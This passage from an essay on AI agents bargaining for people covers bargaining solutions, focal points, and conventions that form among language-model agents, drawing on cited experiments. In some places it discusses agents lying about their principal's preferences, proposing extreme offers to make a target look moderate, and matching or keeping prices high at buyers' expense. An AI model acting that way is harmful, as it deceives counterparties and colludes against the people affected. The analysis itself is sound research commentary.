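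Experiments with assigned preferences could measure this kind of lying directly. Because the researcher knows that Ben can use eight weekends, they can count how often his agent claims another number and check whether the claim helps. The same test could compare an agent told to be honest with one told only to win. It should include cases where a false claim, such as the one about ten weekends, would help under one bargaining solution but not another. An agent that lied only when the bargaining solution made lying useful would be a bigger problem for a platform than one that occasionally made things up.

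### A test that could tell the rules apart

Most of these experiments measured prices, total gains or one side's share. Liu and colleagues also calculated the product of the two sides' gains, which the Nash solution maximises, and the smaller of the two gains, which the egalitarian solution maximises. But buyers and sellers in AgenticPay could adjust the price, so the same contract was best by both measures.

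Fixing the price would change that. Suppose the seller of the chair must charge $80. Slow delivery gives each side a gain of $20, and same-day delivery gives the buyer $45 and the seller $15. If the agents can't use a lottery, the egalitarian solution selects slow delivery because the side that gains less would get $20 instead of $15. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, so it selects same-day delivery (45 × 15 = 675, versus 20 × 20 = 400). Kalai–Smorodinsky also selects same-day delivery.

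An experiment based on the cabin example could distinguish more of the rules. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents divide the ten weekends as twenty single days, and Ben can use at most sixteen. A researcher could run the negotiation once with no alternatives, and again with Ana able to rent a hut worth 6 to her if talks fail. The table shows how many days Ben would get under each rule.

| Rule | No alternatives | Ana can rent a hut |
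|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 9 | 7 |
| Egalitarian | 13 | 9 |
| Plain utilitarian | 0 | 0 |
| Relative utilitarian | 16 | many splits tie |
| Half the days each | 10 | 10 |

The second version is necessary because, in the first, agents that simply halve the days would appear to follow the Nash solution. Telling Nash from Kalai–Smorodinsky would take many repetitions. If Ben's result typically varied by about three days between negotiations, a researcher would need around seventy negotiations to have a good chance of distinguishing an average of nine days from an average of ten.

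An experiment like this would still use invented preferences. Project Deal had real principals, but it recorded their price limits and ratings instead of their utilities, so nobody can calculate which bargaining solution its deals came closest to. The nearest existing data come from Erdogan and colleagues' barter markets, because the agents had no money and the researchers knew every utility. The researchers could score those trades against each bargaining solution without running any new negotiations.

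## How agents could settle on unfair conventions

Most of the experiments described so far involved one negotiation at a time. When many agents negotiate, they can learn from earlier deals what to expect of one another, and those expectations can determine how they share the gains. If every agent expects people to split a cabin half and half, an agent that asks for more than half will usually fail to get a deal. This can happen even if nobody chose that rule and it suits some people badly.

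### Outcomes that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to make matching choices can often do so without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If both chose at random, they would match once in a hundred tries. People match much more often because many choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices *focal points*, meaning outcomes that each party expects the other to choose because they stand out.

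Bargainers also need to coordinate their demands. Many pairs of demands are stable in Nash's demand game, so an agent's best claim depends on what it thinks the other side expects. Anything that makes one division stand out to both agents can determine which one they choose, even if it has nothing to do with what the parties gain.

More than one division can stand out. Five weekends each is the obvious way to share the cabin, but giving Ben 6.7 weekends equalises the gains. The agents can notice the second division only if they know what a weekend is worth to both people. In Roth's lottery-ticket experiments, the two divisions that stood out were an equal split of the tickets and a split that equalised expected winnings. In 1982 Roth and J. Keith Murnighan varied who knew the prizes, and found that the split equalising expected winnings became important only when the person with the smaller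 prize knew both prizes. Otherwise, that person had no argument for more than half the tickets.

An agent that discloses how much its principal values something can therefore give the other side an argument for a larger share. If Ana's agent reveals that a weekend is worth twice as much to her as to Ben, Ben's agent has a reason to ask for 6.7 weekends instead of five.

### When equality has a price

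In most bargaining experiments, people divide a fixed sum of money, so splitting it equally doesn't reduce the total. In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) studied bargaining where equality did reduce the total. They had 112 people negotiate in pairs over 22 short lists of contracts, with a new partner for most lists. Each contract gave both people a fixed number of points, worth £1 for every 20, and neither could pay the other. Each pair had two minutes to exchange messages and click on contracts, and they got nothing unless both clicked on the same one.

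Four of the lists contained the unequal contracts (40, 120) and (120, 40), plus an equal contract that was worth fewer points in each new list. The table shows which type of contract each bargaining solution selects if people care only about their own points and don't use lotteries.

| Equal contract | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian (plain or relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
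| (80, 80) | equal | equal | equal | tie |
| (70, 70) | equal | equal | equal | unequal |
| (60, 60) | unequal | equal | equal | unequal |
| (50, 50) | unequal | equal | equal | unequal |

Almost every pair chose (80, 80) when it was available. As the equal payoff shrank, fewer pairs chose the equal contract, and on some lists more than half settled on an unequal one. This decline was gradual. The Nash solution predicts a sudden switch between equal payoffs of 70 and 60, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions predict no switch. Galeotti and colleagues show that either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could produce a gradual decline if some people dislike inequality and others care about the total, so we can't tell from the decline alone which of the two fits better.

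Equality had limits as a focal point. Pairs strongly tended to avoid an equal contract if another contract gave both of them more, even when the alternatives to (50, 50) gave one person 60 and the other 240. Raising the larger payoff in the unequal contracts also made people less likely to choose the equal contract when it was efficient.

Many pairs chose fairly between two mirror-image contracts by playing rock-paper-scissors in the chat, and they almost always kept to the result although nothing forced the loser to. A fair draw between (40, 120) and (120, 40) is worth 80 points to each person on average, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all select it if lotteries were allowed. Pairs almost never played rock-paper-scissors when the list had only one unequal contract.

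The experiment also tested Nash's independence condition. Suppose a pair would choose (50, 50) from a list that also contains (40, 120) and (120, 40). Under independence, they should still choose (50, 50) if (120, 40) is removed. But in most cases, more pairs chose the equal contract from the list of three than from the list of two. The equal contract looks more like a compromise when each person would do better under a different contract than when only one of them would.

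The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts this for people who care only about their own points. With three contracts, the equal contract gives each person 42% of their best result, while an unequal contract gives one of them only 33%. Once (120, 40) is removed, the first person's best result is 50 points, so (40, 120) gives that person 80% of it and the second person 100%. An earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen supported independence. One person could receive at most 60 cents of a dollar, and pairs still split it equally, although the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given that person 37.5 cents. But an equal split of a dollar is such a strong focal point that this result is weak evidence for independence.

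If agents respond to compromises as people do, Ben's agent could exploit this by proposing an extreme option, which it doesn't expect anyone to accept, to make its real target look moderate.

People also respond less to outside options than the Nash solution predicts. When two risk-neutral people divide a fixed sum, the Nash solution raises a person's share by 50 cents for each extra $1 they would get without a deal. Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich tested this in 2013 by varying what each side would get without a deal, with both sides knowing the amounts, and found that shares moved much less. An agent that learned to bargain from human deals might therefore get Ana less for her rented hut than the one and a half weekends the Nash solution would give her.

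### When halving everything hurts both sides

Agents that settle on a focal point, such as an even split, can also miss a better deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes two agents dividing 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. If they split both goods evenly, each gets a value of 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. If the first takes all of A and the second takes all of B, each gets 200.

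This is the cabin and boat example again, with larger numbers. All five bargaining solutions select the trade over halving. But an agent can propose halving without knowing anything about the other side, while the agents can only find the trade by discovering that they want different things.

Albayaydh and Zhao had two small Llama models negotiate divisions of this kind in ordinary conversation, 30 times each. When the agents agreed, they averaged about 75% and 76% of the largest possible total. Halving everything achieves 75% in the example, so the agents gained little from trading. The averages don't prove that they simply halved everything, and in some transcripts they settled on splits such as 60–40 and 57–43. A fixed format for offers raised the better model's average to about 83% but barely helped the other. Both models are much less capable than current ones.

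Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave newer models a harder problem. Two agents bought resources from a shared stock to complete private projects. A project might need three wood and two stone and be worth 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any resource, both got nothing. Each game had four rounds, and the agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, paired in every combination. All three models could find the best joint plan when they worked alone and saw both sides' projects.

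In 12.5% of the 2,880 rounds, both agents ordered the same amount of a shared resource. Claude did this most often (15.9%) and GPT-5 mini least (10.7%). Of these equal splits, 48.8% fell short of the best joint result. Yao and colleagues consider equal splitting a shortcut that lets agents avoid finding out what each side needs.

The 48.8% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the published results, an average of about 48% of all rounds across the six pairings of models fell short of the best joint result, so equal splits fell short about as often as everything else the agents tried.

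A follow-up test better supports the idea of a shortcut. Yao and colleagues showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before they talked. Equal splits that fell short of the best joint result dropped from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, presumably because the agents could now see how much they would lose by splitting equally. But they reached the best joint result no more often than before (50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9%). They had become more likely to stick with an early plan. When a division had worked but could have been better, they repeated it unchanged 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%.

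A convention between two agents can start with this kind of repetition. In the main experiment, agents with a lasting partner repeated an improvable division 40.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% when one agent lost its memory after every round. The agents also rarely took turns getting the larger reward. The agent that got more changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and pairs alternated through all four rounds in just 2.2% of cases. The people in Galeotti and colleagues' experiment thought of a fair lottery within two minutes, while these agents mostly failed to find turn-taking, the equivalent for a repeated game.

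### How custom forms in a population

In 1993 the economist Peyton Young modelled how a bargaining habit could spread through a society. Two large groups, say landlords and tenants, meet in random pairs and play Nash's demand game. Before each meeting, a person looks at a sample of recent demands by the other group and makes the demand that would have done best against them. Occasionally someone deviates, by mistake or to try something new. One division becomes customary until enough deviations accumulate to push the society to another. If deviations are rare, the society spends most of its time at the division that is hardest to dislodge.

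The cabin example shows which division that is. Suppose there are many people in Ana's position and many in Ben's, and by custom each Ana gets six weekends and each Ben gets four. A few Bens then mistakenly ask for an extra tenth of a weekend. An Ana who gives way loses a tenth of a weekend, or 1.7% of her gain, in every deal, while an Ana who refuses loses her whole gain whenever she meets one of these Bens. An Ana therefore gives way when more than 1.7% of the Bens she remembers have asked for the extra tenth.

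Suppose a few Anas ask for an extra tenth instead. A Ben who agreed would lose 2.5% of his gain, so he refuses until more than 2.5% of the Anas he remembers have asked for it. It takes fewer mistakes to move the custom in the Bens' favour than in the Anas'. The two percentages are equal only at five weekends each, which is the Nash solution. In this model, people reach it without calculating a product or knowing the other side's utilities.

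The outcome shifts in favor of a group that has more information. Suppose each Ben samples twice as many past deals as each Ana. It then takes twice as many mistakes to change what he demands, and the custom settles at 6.7 weekends for Ben. A company whose agents pool their experience from millions of deals might gain a similar advantage over agents that remember only their own. Young also found that when people sometimes change roles, so that a landlord may later be a tenant, an equal split is the most stable custom.

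Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young later built a model in which unequal customs can arise for no good reason. Agents with identical abilities and preferences meet in pairs to play the demand game, and each can demand only 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each agent has a visible label, such as a colour, that is irrelevant to the game. Agents remember what agents of each colour have demanded from them and choose their own demands accordingly.

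Suppose a blue agent happens to remember only red agents that asked for 30 or 70. If more than 43% of them asked for 30, the blue agent's best demand is 70. When blues demand 70, reds learn to ask for 30, because any larger demand leaves them with nothing. This confirms the blues' expectation. The population can end up splitting 70–30 between colours and equally within each colour, even though colour meant nothing at the start.

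Equal division is the most stable custom in the long run, but an unequal one can last for an extremely long time. A blue agent has a reason to lower its demand from 70 to 50 only if more than two-sevenths of the reds it remembers asked for 50. That takes three mistakes if the agent remembers ten meetings, and 29 if it remembers 100. An equal custom is harder to break, since an agent that remembers 100 meetings must face 41 demands for 70 before it lowers its own demand to 30. Software that remembers a lot and rarely makes mistakes could therefore keep an unfair custom going much longer than people would.

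For AI agents, the label could be an agent's underlying model, its platform or its writing style. An agent that learned to expect concessions from a certain company's agents would demand more from them, and those agents might learn to concede.

### Conventions among language models

Experiments have shown parts of this process in language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of one model at random. In each meeting, both agents chose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings, and the prompt did not mention that they belonged to a group.

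Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and populations of Llama 2 took longer. Populations as large as 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even in models that showed no preference for them at first.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. In its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference, so a developer who tested single agents with no history would have found nothing wrong. By the third meeting, the figure was 56.3%. The agent responded differently to mirror-image histories. After failing with M and then Q, it went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. As agents kept meeting, the small lean towards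 M grew until the population favoured it.

The researchers then introduced agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 67% of the population for one model to 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, for another. A company that wanted to change a convention in its own favour might need only a few agents if the existing convention was weak, but it would need a majority if the convention was strong.

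No letter gave one agent more than the other in these experiments, so the agents weren't bargaining. The experiments show that language models can form conventions, and that a population can develop a bias its members don't show individually. The conclusion that deployed agents will settle on unequal shares also depends on the model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, because Ashery and colleagues left unequal payoffs to later work. Their populations also consisted of copies of the same model with the same instructions, whereas deployed agents will come from several developers and have different instructions from their principals.

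Agents from different developers may not find the same focal points. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models coordination questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. The models often matched or beat the people. But people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions, where many of them relied on cultural associations while the models tended to choose the most central option. Prompting the models to choose the most culturally relevant option raised them to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B sometimes reasoned at length and then chose the first option on a list, even though the researchers had shuffled it.

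A preference for the centre might lead bargaining agents to halve whatever quantity they are discussing, such as days, chips or the gap between two opening offers. Aharon and colleagues did not test this directly.

In a game closer to bargaining, two players divided disks on a board without communicating. If both assigned a disk to the same player, that player received its value. If they disagreed, both lost 20% of its value. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearest player, and it had few disputes with the human players, whose moves had been recorded earlier. The humans averaged 32.0 points against GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 against the smaller GPT-oss-20B, while each model averaged about 28.5. A convention based on distance avoids conflict, but it favors whoever happens to be nearer the valuable disks.

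Models from different companies seem to coordinate about equally well. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, coordination rates ranged only from 62% to 85% across 25 models. Each rate is an average over several different games, so similar rates don't show that the models would divide gains the same way. The models differed far more in how often they cooperated in games like the prisoner's dilemma, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

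Cooperation also changed a lot between model generations. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A convention that worked for one generation of agents could break down when a company updates its model. Agents can also waste gains by demanding too little. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% of the prize in Nash's demand game, so if two of them met, at least 18% would go unclaimed.

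Agents that share a model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Even when they could not talk to each other, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

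The pricing experiment is the most direct evidence that language models can form a convention at someone else's expense, in this case the buyers'. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that some variety could help. When the two sides' projects conflicted most, Claude paired with GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8% of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

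### Publishing a default

A platform or standards body could publish a default bargaining rule before agents develop their own customs, which are harder to change once agents expect them. *Virtual Agent Economies* makes a similar argument for guardrails in general. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to supervise them as they act.

A default would prevent many failed deals. Suppose a third of agents insist on the Nash solution, a third on Kalai–Smorodinsky and a third on the egalitarian solution. If agents are paired at random, then in a third of cabin negotiations Ben's agent claims more than Ana's will concede, and the cabin stands empty. In another third, the two claims add up to fewer than ten weekends, so the agents still have to divide the rest. If both agents follow a published default and agree on the facts, neither problem arises.

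But a default also applies one rule's bias to every negotiation. If the default is Kalai–Smorodinsky, everyone whose job limits them to eight weekends gets 4.4 instead of the five they would get under the Nash solution. If the default is the Nash solution, someone as afraid of risk as Ben in the earlier example gets 3.3 weekends instead of five. People with little money may have more to fear from a failed deal, in which case the Nash default would regularly favour richer people. The same people lose every time under a universal default, whereas if agents used a mixture of rules, someone who lost under one might gain under another.

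Details in the wording of agents' instructions could also have large effects. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, cites research by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language-model sellers learned to keep prices high, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how high. A developer who words one agent's instructions badly harms that agent's principal, but thousands of developers who copy the same badly worded default could shift the terms of a whole market.

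A bad default might also be hard to correct. In Young's model, a society moves away from a poor custom because people make mistakes and try new demands. Agents that follow a default exactly do neither, and they produce no evidence about how another rule would have worked. A platform could let two principals choose a different rule together, or it could test other rules in a small share of negotiations and compare the results. Such trials would need consent, since some people would get a worse deal.

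The alternative to a published default is a custom that nobody wrote. Baronchelli, who also worked on the letter-choosing experiments, points out that people authorise their agents to make deals but never authorise the terms that come to prevail across all those deals. He asks whether someone harmed by such an outcome can reach anybody with the authority to put it right. If Ben's agent keeps accepting three weekends because agents like it have learned to expect three, he has nobody obvious to complain to, since each company can truthfully reply that its agent made a deal both sides accepted.

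A published default has an author, so Ben would know where to complain, but the author may have little reason to listen. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer to divide power among several institutions, as markets do. For a bargaining default, that could mean having someone other than the platform that writes the rule judge complaints about it.

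Whoever judges the complaints would need more evidence than Ben can provide. He knows he got 4.4 weekends, but not whether people with jobs like his get less across the platform. The participants in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker model represented them, and a bias in a shared rule would be even harder to notice, because everyone Ben could compare himself with would be under the same rule. To find it, someone would need access to many people's deals and some information about what those people wanted.
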